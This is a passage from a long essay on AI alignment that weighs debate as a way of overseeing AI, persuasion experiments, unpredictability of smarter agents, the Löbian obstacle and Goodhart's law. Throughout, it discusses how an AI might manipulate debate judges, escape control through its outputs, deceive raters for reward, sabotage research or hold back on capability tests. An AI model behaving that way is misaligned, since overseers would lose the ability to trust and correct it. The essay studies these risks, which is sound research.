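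Three items in Yudkowsky's earlier list can be combined into an answer. In item 8, he argues that the best methods for solving the problems we care about also solve problems we would rather leave unsolved, just as nobody can build a system that can drive red cars but not blue ones. An AI that can work out how an unfamiliar protein behaves may also be able to work out how an overseer behaves. In item 10, he adds that an AI much smarter than people could probably escape their control just by producing outputs that they look at. In item 5, he warns that if developers keep their system weak enough to be safe, somebody else will soon build a stronger one.

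Item 8 makes it likely that some persuasive ability will come with research ability, but it doesn't establish how much. Its example of red and blue cars is an easy case, because driving either takes the same skill, whereas many excellent mathematicians would make poor salesmen. Christiano's reply requires only a gap between the two abilities that lasts long enough to be useful. Debate is a harder problem for his reply, because it rewards AIs for convincing people, so developers who rely on it will be training both abilities at once.

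### How debate is supposed to work

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AIs that know more than they do. In its simplest form it goes like this:

1. Two AIs, Alice and Bob, see the same question.
2. Each states an answer, and they may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides who said the most useful true things.
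5. Training rewards the winner at the loser's expense.

Suppose two AIs, Alice and Bob, debate where a human judge should go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't have to think of the passport or the express service, because each AI has a reason to mention whatever hurts the other's case. The scheme depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie.

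Irving and colleagues support this with a theorem about an idealised version of debate, in which the judge is a simple computer program. Suppose Alice says how many prime numbers there are below a million. She also has to say how many lie in the lower half of that range, which fixes her figure for the upper half. If her total is wrong, at least one of the two figures is wrong, and Bob says which. They divide that half in the same way, and after about 20 rounds they disagree about a single number, which is the only one the judge has to test. In general, if both debaters play perfectly, a judge with a reasonable amount of time can use debate to settle any question in the class PSPACE, which contains every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

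The theorem says that one can *choose* a judge for which this works. That judge is a fixed program that always carries out its check correctly, and nothing the debaters say can confuse it. To see how much depends on this, take a debate in which Alice makes one statement, x, and Bob makes one reply, y. Write H(q, x, y) = 1 if the judge sides with Alice on question q. Alice can be sure of winning if

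∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1

or in other words, if she can say something to which Bob has no successful reply. With a good judge, this holds only when she is right. Now suppose there is a statement m that makes the judge side with Alice whatever the question is and whatever Bob says. Then the formula is true for every q, and her winning tells us nothing about whether she is right. An unlimited persuader is a debater who can always find such an m.

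Irving and colleagues think it unlikely that a single short sentence could take over someone's mind, so they suggest keeping statements short to give Bob time to point out what Alice is doing. They also expect that early attempts at manipulation might show up in the results, for example if whoever speaks first starts winning every time. But they acknowledge that this would not catch an AI whose first successful attempt also sets it free.

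Real judges may have more ordinary weaknesses. In a small experiment, Irving and colleagues trained a network to recognise handwritten digits from six pixels, and it was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random. When an honest AI and a lying AI took turns choosing the pixels, the network sided with the honest one for 88.9% of the images. The successful lies were concentrated where the network was weak, and passing off a 4 as a 9 was particularly easy. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) found that slanted rhetoric moved human judges of AI debates towards whichever side used it, whether or not that side was right.

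### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Debate can fail even when the judge is impossible to manipulate. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano reported that in debates with human debaters and judges, a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that the opponent had no practical way to find. They called this the problem of *obfuscated arguments*.

A quick test can show that a very large number, the product of two primes, is not prime, but finding its factors could take longer than anyone can wait. Alice claims that such a number is prime. She divides the range of possible factors into ten intervals and says that none of them contains a factor. Bob knows she is wrong about at least one interval, but he has to guess which, and he will probably guess wrong. The original theorem avoids this problem only because it allows the debaters unlimited computing power.

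Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed protocols in which an honest debater needs only a manageable amount of computing, even against an opponent with vastly more. The protocols require the debaters to write out the whole argument in a form people could check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the written argument can be far too long for an AI to produce, even when the AI's own reasoning is short.

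*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a debate in which Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that each is true. Alice then picks a claim whose probability she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low, and they repeat the process on that claim. She earns a reward if she is right about the direction, and the reward is larger the further off Bob was. In the last round, human judgement settles the matter.

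If Alice has hidden one false claim among ten and neither she nor Bob can find it, Bob can give each claim a 10% chance of being false. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, so Bob is off by only 0.1. If she hides the flaw again in the next round, he is off by about 0.01, so she gains almost nothing by obfuscating.

The cost falls on honest provers, because Bob can also cast a little doubt on every part of a sound argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require an honest argument to be *stable*. If each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion may have at most a probability ρε of changing, for some modest number ρ. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug found that it works. To overturn the majority, a quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong, which gives ρ = 4. An argument with a hundred steps that all have to be right has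 ρ = 100, and many mathematical proofs are like this. (The authors suggest leaving those to proof-checking software.)

Given a stable argument whose parts she can answer, an honest Alice earns an average of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of times the argument is split. If Alice is right only a fraction c of the time, Bob can hold her average to about c times that amount, without needing much more computing power than she has. This second guarantee holds even for unstable arguments, so when stability fails the protocol may reject true claims but still does not reward false ones. (The first version of the proof contained an error in the definition of stability, which the current version corrects.)

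This is real progress on obfuscation, but the proof treats human judgement as an oracle that always returns the right answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave systematic human error to other work. Their protocol does reduce the judge's exposure to persuasion, because the judge assesses only a small piece of evidence at the end, which Alice must produce without seeing the rest of the debate. This makes the judge's task a little more like tic-tac-toe. But the evidence still comes from Alice, and an unlimited persuader could, by definition, use it to corrupt the judge.

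*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, 2025) lists four things developers would have to show before relying on debate to stop an AI from sabotaging research: that the AI has become good at debating, that being good at debating implies being mostly honest, that the AI will stay honest after release, and that its work can tolerate some errors. An AI that could persuade its overseers of anything would be excellent at debating whether or not it was honest, so the second condition would fail.

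### What experiments have measured

Researchers have begun to measure how persuasive AIs are. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults each discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models instructed to persuade them. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which averaged nine minutes. Combining the most persuasive model, training and instructions would shift opinion by an estimated 15.9 points compared with a control group, or 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed.

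Larger models were more persuasive, but only by about 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in the computing used to train them. If that continued, gaining another 16 points would take ten billion times as much computing. Training methods mattered more. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points. A small open model rose from about 6 points to 9, level with a version of GPT-4o, when a second model trained to predict what would persuade people selected its replies. In the dispute about timing, these results support Christiano's view that developers can influence how persuasive an AI becomes. But OpenAI has not said what changed between the two versions of GPT-4o, and if it was not aiming at persuasion, the difference is an example of the spillover Yudkowsky warned about.

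*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AIs with people in four experiments covering 18,978 conversations. Ordinary members of the public shifted the other person's opinion by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, elite debaters, including four world champions, by 8.3, and the AIs by about 13. Among participants who began by opposing a policy, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, against 24–34% for the groups of human persuaders. Coaching the debaters with the AI that had beaten them did not significantly improve their results.

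The AIs did no better than the coached debaters when the researchers made them write at the debaters' length and speed. Normally the AIs wrote messages of almost 300 words in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. The AIs' usual advantage seems to have come from making more factual claims, about 37 in a conversation instead of 12, and participants could hardly tell the accurate claims from the inaccurate ones. This is a problem for overseers who have to judge facts they cannot check. But an advantage that comes from volume is very different from the incomprehensible methods of item 36, and the result gives some support to the original debate proposal's suggestion that statements should be short.

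Most of the effect also wore off. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AIs' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect. That is less reassuring for an overseer than for a voter, because an AI may only have to mislead an overseer once, on the day of the decision.

### Systems far beyond today's

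None of these experiments found a limit on persuasion. The 2025 study mentions theories that human persuadability has hard psychological limits, but it did not test them. The 15.9-point estimate is for the best combination of methods tested in the study, and a later system might find a better one. A plateau in future experiments would not settle the matter, because item 36 concerns methods that nobody has yet thought of, and a steady rise would not show that persuasion is unlimited.

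An average shift of 13 points across thousands of people is also little help in judging whether an AI could talk one particular engineer into one particular act. The participants were paid volunteers giving opinions on policy, with nobody present to argue the other side. Overseers can take their time, consult colleagues and hear from an opposing AI, but they may also spend years in conversation with the same system. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) points out that such studies do not record how often models resort to manipulation. Because the researchers told the models to persuade, we can learn from the results what models can do, but very little about what they are trying to do.

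No scheme that depends on a person judging what an AI produces has a good answer to this objection if the AI is as far beyond us as the one in item 36. On the redirection reading, the objection gives anyone who expects to face such an AI without knowing its motives a reason to use judges that cannot be persuaded, or not to build it. But the objection does not refute a proposal to use debate on a much weaker system whose research might help with the next one. To refute that proposal, a critic has to argue that the weaker system is already too persuasive for its judges.

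Developers could test this by training a copy of the system to mislead judges on questions with known answers and measuring how often it succeeds. They could then stop relying on debate when the error rate is too high for the work involved. The test would be informative only if the copy tried its hardest, and an AI that wanted to keep its judges' trust would have a reason to hold back.

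## The objection that a smarter agent cannot be predicted

An AI that never tried to manipulate anyone could still surprise its overseers by doing things they would not have thought of. Fiction writers face a version of this problem, because an author cannot work out what a much cleverer character would do. When the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge tried to write a story about a human with amplified intelligence, the editor John Campbell rejected it with the words "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

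Yudkowsky developed this into a general claim about minds, known as *Vinge's principle*. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on a reference site Yudkowsky contributed to, explains it using the example of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov. Anyone who could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move could play as well as Deep Blue by making the same moves. So nobody who plays worse than Deep Blue, including its programmers, can reliably predict its moves.

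A reader commenting on Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* objected that a person could predict every move Deep Blue makes by running its program by hand on paper. That is true, but it would take far too long, so the principle concerns what people can predict with the time and tools they have. The principle fails for games as simple as tic-tac-toe, where most adults already know the best move.

### From surprising moves to unsafe AI

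Yudkowsky applies the principle to AI in items 28 to 30 of his list on MIRI's website. A powerful AI considers options that people do not, so people cannot foresee everything it might do (item 28). The consequences of its outputs depend on the real world, which people only partly understand, so they cannot tell by inspecting an output whether its consequences will be good (item 29). If the AI can do something important that people cannot already do, it must know something they don't, and their own knowledge will not be enough to work out everything its plan would lead to (item 30).

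In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) argues by contradiction that nobody can precisely and consistently predict what a superintelligence will do, even if they know its goals. A superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person. If a person could accurately predict its decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would therefore be as smart as the superintelligence. Yampolskiy concludes that "100% safe AI" will always be impossible, though people can still make AI safer because they can predict some things about the systems they design.

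The proof does not support the conclusion about safety. Yampolskiy argues that nobody can always predict an AI's next action, but to know that the AI is safe, one only has to know that its action will be one of the safe ones. Deep Blue's opponents could not predict its next move, but they could be sure that it would be legal, because the program chose only among legal moves. Yudkowsky (2015) makes a similar point in *Cognitive uncontainability* about a novice who plays a top chess program. The novice cannot imagine everything the program might do on the board, but knows that it will not knock the board over.

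Vinge's principle alone does not rule out guarantees, and Yudkowsky never thought it did. The Arbital article explicitly rejects the idea that we can know nothing about minds smarter than our own. Yampolskiy may have better reasons for ruling out guarantees, including Rice's theorem, which limits what programs can determine about other programs.

### Predicting the result of a chess game

A critic might fall back on a weaker claim, that if we cannot predict an agent's actions we cannot be confident about how things will turn out. Chess provides a parity test for this, because chess players have ratings. Under the system devised by the physicist Arpad Elo, a player rated *d* points above an opponent has an expected score of

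E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. If the players have equal ratings, E is 0.5. With a gap of 400 points it is 1/1.1, or about 0.91, and with a gap of 800 points it is 1/1.01, or about 0.99. A club player will find it harder to guess the moves of an opponent 800 points stronger than those of one 400 points stronger, but easier to guess who will win. So the critic's argument gives a false result for chess.

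Arbital calls this combination of less confidence about the actions and more confidence about the outcome *Vingean uncertainty*, and explains it with an imaginary program called RandomBlue. In each position, you assign a probability to each legal move Deep Blue could make, and RandomBlue picks a move at random with those probabilities. Your predictions about the next move are the same for both programs, but you would much rather play against RandomBlue. If Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, the move is probably strong for a reason you missed, and you should lower your estimate of your chances of winning, whereas the same move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

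### Knowing what the player wants

The chess example helps the proposer of an alignment scheme only if the AI's goal is known. Deep Blue's programmers knew it would try to win because they had written the instructions it used to compare positions. Developers today train their systems instead of writing their goals, and the critic and the proposer disagree about whether training has produced the intended goal.

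Suppose you bet on a player rated 800 points above the opponent, but you think there is a 30% chance that somebody has paid the player to lose. Losing on purpose is easy, so the player's expected score is 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0, or about 0.69. If the two players were equally good, it would be 0.35. Greater skill can nearly eliminate the risk that the player tries to win and fails, but it doesn't change the risk that the player loses on purpose, so the expected score can never rise above 0.7.

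A long record of wins may not help much either, since a bribed player could win every game before the one that matters. Yampolskiy quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom as suggesting that we could predict much about the distant future from the values of whoever creates the first superintelligence, because the superintelligence would arrange the world to suit those values. This suggestion assumes that the creators can give it their values.

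We can predict some things about an agent without knowing its goal. Arbital gives the example of a giant alien machine with superconducting cables. We could guess that the cables carry electricity efficiently without knowing what the electricity is for. We can similarly predict that an AI with unknown goals will try to acquire energy and other resources, but that is a large part of what people worry about.

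### Four kinds of knowledge

Critics and proposers often use the word "predict" for several kinds of knowledge that have quite different requirements.

| What someone might know | Example from chess | What they need in order to know it |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent will do next | Deep Blue's next move | the ability to play as well as Deep Blue |
| How things will turn out | Deep Blue will beat a club player | its goal, and roughly how strong it is |
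| Whether a particular output is good | the sequence it has found really does force checkmate | the patience to go through every reply |
| Whether the design has a certain property | it will never make an illegal move | an understanding of the code that lists the moves |

Vinge's principle rules out only the knowledge in the first row, and hardly any alignment scheme depends on that. Debate and human ratings depend on checking outputs. A proof about the design can also cover outputs that nobody has seen yet, but the properties that are easy to prove tend to be modest. In an example from the *MIRI Technical Research Agenda*, engineers could use existing verification techniques to make sure that a drone obeys certain rules of engagement. Verifying an artificial general that runs an entire war would be a different problem, because the general needs the freedom to come up with strategies that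 nobody expected.

### Proving that a successor is safe

The same difficulty arises for an AI that improves itself or builds a better AI. It has to decide whether to trust the new system without knowing what that system will do, since a system whose every action it could predict would be no smarter than itself. This kind of reasoning is called *Vingean reflection*, and people do it all the time. *Embedded Agency* (2019) uses the example of someone who plans a driving route before visiting a new city but trusts their future self to manage the details. Yudkowsky's *Vingean reflection* gives the example of Deep Blue's programmers, who looked at how the program searched through possible games and formed a justified but abstract belief that it was trying to win.

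MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarises a paper in which Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares tried to make abstract reasoning about a smarter successor precise. The usual model of a rational agent, which maximises expected utility, leaves no room for such reasoning, so they reviewed research on agents that use formal proofs instead.

Suppose agent A takes an action only if it can prove from a set of axioms, T, that the action is safe. A wants to build a more capable agent, B, that follows the same rule with the same axioms. A cannot list everything B will do, so it has to prove a statement about all of B's actions at once:

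for every action b, if B takes b, then b is safe.

A knows that B will take b only if T proves that b is safe. But A still has to show that T's proofs of safety are correct. If P stands for "b is safe" and □P for "T proves P", then A needs T to prove □P → P for every b.

Unfortunately, a theorem proved by the logician Martin Löb implies that T can prove □P → P only if it can also prove P. This follows from Kurt Gödel's theorem that no consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic can prove its own consistency. Suppose T proves □P → P. Adding ¬P (not P) to T's axioms gives a larger set that proves that T does not prove P. T does not prove P exactly when the larger set is consistent, so the larger set proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, it must be inconsistent, which means that T proves P.

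A can therefore get its general guarantee about B only if T proves that every possible action is safe, even the dangerous ones, and axioms that prove this are useless. This is the *Löbian obstacle*, which Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described in 2013. A could give B a weaker set of axioms that T can prove reliable, but then each generation could prove less than the last. *A simple model of the Löbstacle* describes how some ways of weakening the requirement of proof lead to endless procrastination. If an agent has to press a button eventually and trusts its successor to press it, it can leave the job until tomorrow, and its successor can do the same the next day.

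Researchers have made some progress toward avoiding both traps. According to *Embedded Agency*, the results up to 2019 applied only to limited kinds of agent, such as ones that accept any option above a certain threshold instead of looking for the best. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) showed that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once agents can reason about themselves, and proposed two logics that avoid the problem. Amin's *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* suggests requiring self-modifying programs to attach a proof to every modification. None of this guarantees anything about a large trained network, and Fallenstein and Soares themselves thought real agents were unlikely to act entirely on formal proofs.

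Löb's theorem rules out only one very demanding kind of trust, so the Löbian obstacle may not be a reason to give up. Mathematicians cannot prove from their own axioms that those axioms are consistent, yet they rely on one another's theorems and expect to rely on their own future work. That kind of trust is still available, but it rests on long experience with the axioms, and nobody has comparable experience with an AI that rewrites itself.

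### Whether checking is easier than doing

Overseers who cannot predict an AI or prove much about its design can still try to check its output. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano thinks this is more promising than Yudkowsky does, because in almost every field of research and development verification is "much, much easier than generation". Yudkowsky ends item 30 by denying that any AI output could both save the world and be something people could safely check before using it. By saving the world he means stopping everyone else from building an AI that would destroy it.

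Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree partly because they have different outputs in mind. Christiano is thinking of contributions to alignment research, and does not believe that any single act has to be decisive. If an AI proposes a better training method, researchers can test it on a small model and discard it if it fails. Yudkowsky is thinking of something more like his stock example, an AI that builds tiny machines to destroy the world's AI chips. Nobody could test such a plan first. Christiano also concedes part of item 29. He lists as a hard problem for alignment bad actions that have no consequences people could recognise for many years, by which time the world may have become too complicated for anyone to judge them.

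Research varies a lot in how easy it is to check. Carlsmith, in an essay on getting AIs to do alignment research, is optimistic about work that people can evaluate by experiment or formal methods, and less so about conceptual work, which people test mainly by thinking about it. When people can't test a result well, they often judge it by its source. Someone who knows no string theory can still have good reason to trust a textbook written by professors of the subject. Carlsmith points out that this is harder with AIs, because we usually have better evidence that a colleague is trying to do good research than that an AI is. A second AI could check the first one's work, but *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) argues that somebody would then have to verify the second AI.

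### Proofs and plans

Item 30 concludes too quickly that we cannot check an AI's work if it knows something we don't. Sometimes the AI can supply the missing knowledge along with the answer. In 2026 AI systems proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and wrote some of the proofs in a form that the program Lean could check. Lean accepts a proof only if each step follows from the rules of logic. Nobody had to predict these proofs or trust the AI that found them. To pass off a false theorem, an AI would have to find a fault in Lean itself.

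In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) used Lean to check their proof that no program can approve all the changes that would improve an AI and reject all the others. In the proof, one program is better than another if it outputs 1 on input 0 and the other does not. They argue that the result also holds for much more general definitions of "better". Lean can confirm that the theorem follows from the definition, but a person has to judge how relevant the definition is to what people want from an AI.

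This gap between a definition and what people care about is much wider for plans, because a plan's success depends on facts about the world that may appear nowhere in a proof. Suppose an AI proposes to wipe out malaria by releasing genetically altered mosquitoes. Given a set of equations for how mosquitoes breed and spread, Lean could check a proof that the species carrying the disease would die out, but not whether real mosquitoes obey the equations or whether the equations leave out some animal that depends on them for food. Somebody would also have to write "and does no serious harm" as a formula.

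A trial on a remote island would test some of those facts, and people usually test plans this way when they cannot fully work them out in advance. A trial would help less if the AI wanted it to go well and the full release to go badly. Items 28 to 30 are therefore strongest against a scheme whose only safeguard is a person reading and approving the AI's plan. They are much weaker against a scheme that asks the AI for proofs, or for research that people can test on a small scale, though the developers would then have to give up the AI's plans.

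## The claim that every proxy breaks under strong optimization

Developers cannot train an AI directly on whether the world has become better, so they train it on a *proxy*, something they can measure instead, such as a rating or a test score. In *Why Agent Foundations?*, Wentworth (2022) tells a story about a Soviet nail factory. Planners rewarded the factory for the number of nails it made, and it made huge numbers of tiny, useless ones. They then rewarded total weight, and it made nails like lumps of steel. The story illustrates *Goodhart's law*, the principle that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure.

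Wentworth uses the law against most alignment proposals. A person can label plans as good or bad well enough in everyday life, where things that look good usually are good. But an AI that searches very hard for plans that earn the label "good" will find ones that only look good. At the extreme, it might build what Wentworth calls a "Potemkin village world", which looks amazing but may have no living people behind the facade. Perfect labels would not remove the problem, because the AI might still learn a proxy goal that matches the labels in training but not elsewhere.

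Several items on Yudkowsky's list, on MIRI's website, apply the same idea to particular proxies. Item 18, that an AI can earn a reward by deceiving the people who grant it, is a special case of item 19. Developers know how to train a system on what its sensors record and on the rewards it receives, but not on things out in the world. Nobody knows a function of a webcam's picture that guarantees the safety of the people outside the frame. In item 20, Yudkowsky adds that an AI that learned and maximised human ratings perfectly would kill the raters. Item 27 is about tools that read an AI's thoughts. Training against a detector of hostile thoughts makes them less frequent, but also produces some that the detector misses.

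Christiano rejects much of the list but accepts a good deal of this claim. He writes in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* that there is probably no physically implemented reward he would be happy for an arbitrarily smart AI to optimise as hard as possible.

### When it is a theorem

An imperfect proxy can withstand strong optimization if its error is small for every option. Suppose a proxy never differs from true value by more than ε, and an AI picks the option with the highest proxy score. That option's true value is at most ε below its score, and the truly best option's score is at most ε below its true value. The AI's choice is therefore at most 2ε worse than the best option, however hard it searches. Wentworth raises this case in a comment under *Why Agent Foundations?* to show that Goodhart problems are "about generalization, not approximation". A proxy breaks when it is badly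 wrong about some options and optimization leads the AI to choose one of them.

A proxy is unhackable if no change in an AI's behaviour can raise the proxy while lowering the true reward. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) cites a 2022 result that, trivial cases aside, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks behaviours exactly as the true reward does. An AI could therefore hack almost any proxy, but training may not lead it to do so, and the loss in true reward may be small.

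Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a stronger result about proxies that omit some of what people value. In their model, people value several attributes of the world, limited resources force trade-offs between them, and the proxy includes only some of them. An optimiser gains nothing by spending resources on an omitted attribute. If it settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value.

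One of their examples is a system that recommends content. Its designers value ad revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the community's well-being, and true value is the sum of these four attributes. The squares of the attributes cannot add up to more than 100. Suppose that no attribute can fall below zero, and that the proxy counts only revenue and engagement, which start low.

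| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy rises throughout, while true value rises at first and then falls below its starting point. The final loss is modest only because of the floor at zero. To prove that the loss can be arbitrarily large, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that at least one ignored attribute can fall very low, which is easy to accept if that attribute is whether people stay alive. They also assume that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable, and that nobody ever changes the proxy.

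A proxy can also go wrong by rewarding something that matters only as a means. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses proxies that give some reward for a step on the way to a goal, as if someone valued having money as well as what it buys. In its main example, an agent can get a twentieth of the goal's reward by staying at the intermediate step. Reaching the goal leads to a long period without reward, so staying at the intermediate step gives the highest average proxy reward.

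### Noisy proxies and their tails

Some proxies leave nothing out but are noisy. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the proxy score as U = V + X, where V is true value and X is an error. Suppose first that X is independent of V. The effect on V when an AI selects for very high U then depends on how quickly large errors become rare. Errors are *light-tailed* if their probability falls at least exponentially with size, and *heavy-tailed* if it falls more slowly than any exponential.

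Suppose the true value of an AI's answers follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, each answer's score is its true value plus an error, and the AI picks at random among answers that score above 10. If the errors follow the same bell curve, an answer that scores 10 most likely has a value of about 5 and an error of about 5. The chosen answers then have an average true value of about 5, and raising the threshold to 100 raises that average to about 50.

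Suppose instead that the chance of an error larger than x is 1/x³, for any x above 1. One error in a thousand exceeds 10, while practically no answer has a true value that high. Almost every high score therefore comes from a big error on an ordinary answer. The average true value is about 0.3 among answers that score above 10, and about 0.03 among answers that score above 100. Stronger selection makes the result worse, and in the limit it is no better than choosing at random.

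Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic, which seems too strong because the result is only an average answer. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, where over-optimising the measure is useless, from a strong form, where it does harm. They too prove that the tail of the error determines which form applies.

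Whether the error is independent of quality matters as much as how heavy its tail is. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a grader that is erratic about ordinary answers and exact about very good and very bad ones. Its errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. But only ordinary answers can get a very high score by luck, so high scores go mostly to them. Selecting answers above a score threshold therefore cannot raise their average quality far above the ordinary range, however high the threshold is.

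### What experiments have measured

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect in language models from the GPT-3 family. Human ratings were too expensive, so a large "gold" reward model played the part of the humans. Smaller reward models learned from its judgements and served as the proxy. In *best-of-n sampling*, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite. Gao and colleagues measured how far this moves the model from its original behaviour by the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions:

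KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed

R = d(a − bd)

where a and b depend on the proxy. If a = 1 and b = 0.1, the gold score rises to 2.5 at d = 5 and returns to zero at d = 10. These numbers are only an illustration, but they show how much searching a given d requires. Reaching d = 5 takes about 200 billion answers per question, and d = 10 takes about 7 × 10^43. Gao and colleagues went up to 60,000 answers, or d ≈ 3.2, and the formula, which they had chosen after seeing results only up to 1,000, predicted the rest well. In their experiments many of the proxies were poor enough for the decline to start within that range.

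Larger reward models had a smaller b, and more training data also helped. A larger language model did not exploit the proxy more than a smaller one, though they compared only two sizes. They also warned that their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and that the curves might not hold for models that could.

Independent bell-curve noise can't explain these results, because it would slow the rise in the gold score without reversing it. Kwa and colleagues later sampled scores from two open reward models and found them mostly consistent with light tails. They suspect the errors depend on quality, because the features that wrongly raise a reward model's score also tend to make answers worse.

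Rafailov and colleagues later found the same pattern in methods that train on human preferences without a separate reward model (*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, 2024). The background section of *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) lists earlier, mixed evidence on the effect of model size. Larger reward models give better gold scores, but more capable agents often exploit a badly specified reward, scoring higher on the proxy and lower on the true reward.

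Aouad and colleagues asked how much optimization a given amount of data can support. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons, and sampled up to 8,192 answers per question. The best true reward they could reach grew roughly as the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. The trend held even when they added enough noise to change a third of the labels.

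Their theory, which assumes bell-curve rewards, explains why more data helps so little. Even if every comparison is relevant to every question, the best possible improvement is about 3.8 standard deviations with 600 comparisons and 5.2 with 300,000. The KL divergence that a developer can safely allow grows only with the logarithm of the amount of data, so doubling that divergence requires roughly squaring the amount of data. A proxy good enough for very strong optimization would therefore need an enormous amount of data, although the theory sets no ceiling on what proxies can achieve.

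### Exams, markets and animal breeding

Optimization doesn't always ruin imperfect proxies. Exams are still useful even though students optimize for marks. Some students cram and forget, but people who pass medical exams usually know more medicine than people who fail. Similarly, Wentworth notes that competitive markets and reputations largely solved the problem of getting good nails long before anyone had a mathematical theory of markets.

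Breeders select animals for traits they can measure, and the results are often useful and sometimes unhealthy. Christiano thinks breeding is a better analogy for training an AI than natural selection, because breeders can change what they select for. If people were bred for friendliness, he thinks they would quite likely be friendly across the current range of human abilities. If the smartest of the friendly people ran the programme carefully, he thinks it might break down only when abilities were far beyond that range.

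A critic can answer that something holds the optimiser back in all these cases. Hospitals watch new doctors at work, and customers who get bad nails go elsewhere. Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2024) argue that a diverse and changing pool of agents reduces proxy failure. A single very powerful AI would lack that diversity. These differences are real, but they narrow the objection considerably, from every proxy to a fixed proxy that a powerful optimiser pursues and nobody can correct.

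"The proxy breaks" can mean that it breaks somewhat, that it breaks in the limit of unlimited optimization, or that it breaks catastrophically at the optimization strength a developer uses. Nearly every proxy breaks somewhat, since selecting for a high score also selects for errors in the score, but a scheme can survive that. Yudkowsky and Christiano are probably right that any fixed reward breaks in the limit, because a sufficiently capable AI could seize whatever mechanism issues the reward. But a scheme that limits optimization does not need a reward that withstands unlimited optimization, so to defeat it, a critic has to show that its proxy breaks catastrophically at the strength it uses.

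In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) try to establish when to expect catastrophe from an AI that knows its environment and maximises a fixed reward based on outcomes. They define a catastrophe as an outcome clearly worse than random behaviour would produce. An untrained robot just falls over, whereas a superintelligent robot with a random goal might rearrange the world. Under their conditions, a safe reward has to contain an impractical amount of information. Specifying one safe outcome might take terabytes, and the reward would have to specify perhaps millions or billions of them, because the AI may be unable to bring about any particular one.

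The proof assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. Marklund and colleagues relax this by grouping similar outcomes, but the AI still learns nothing about one group from another. Reward models are useful only because they generalise better than that, and the two sides disagree about how well they generalise to very unfamiliar situations. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that most known cases of reward hacking are benign. They also prove that even with a very uninformative proxy, the right small amount of optimization can beat none, a result they call "Goldilocks' Law".

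### What each way out gives up

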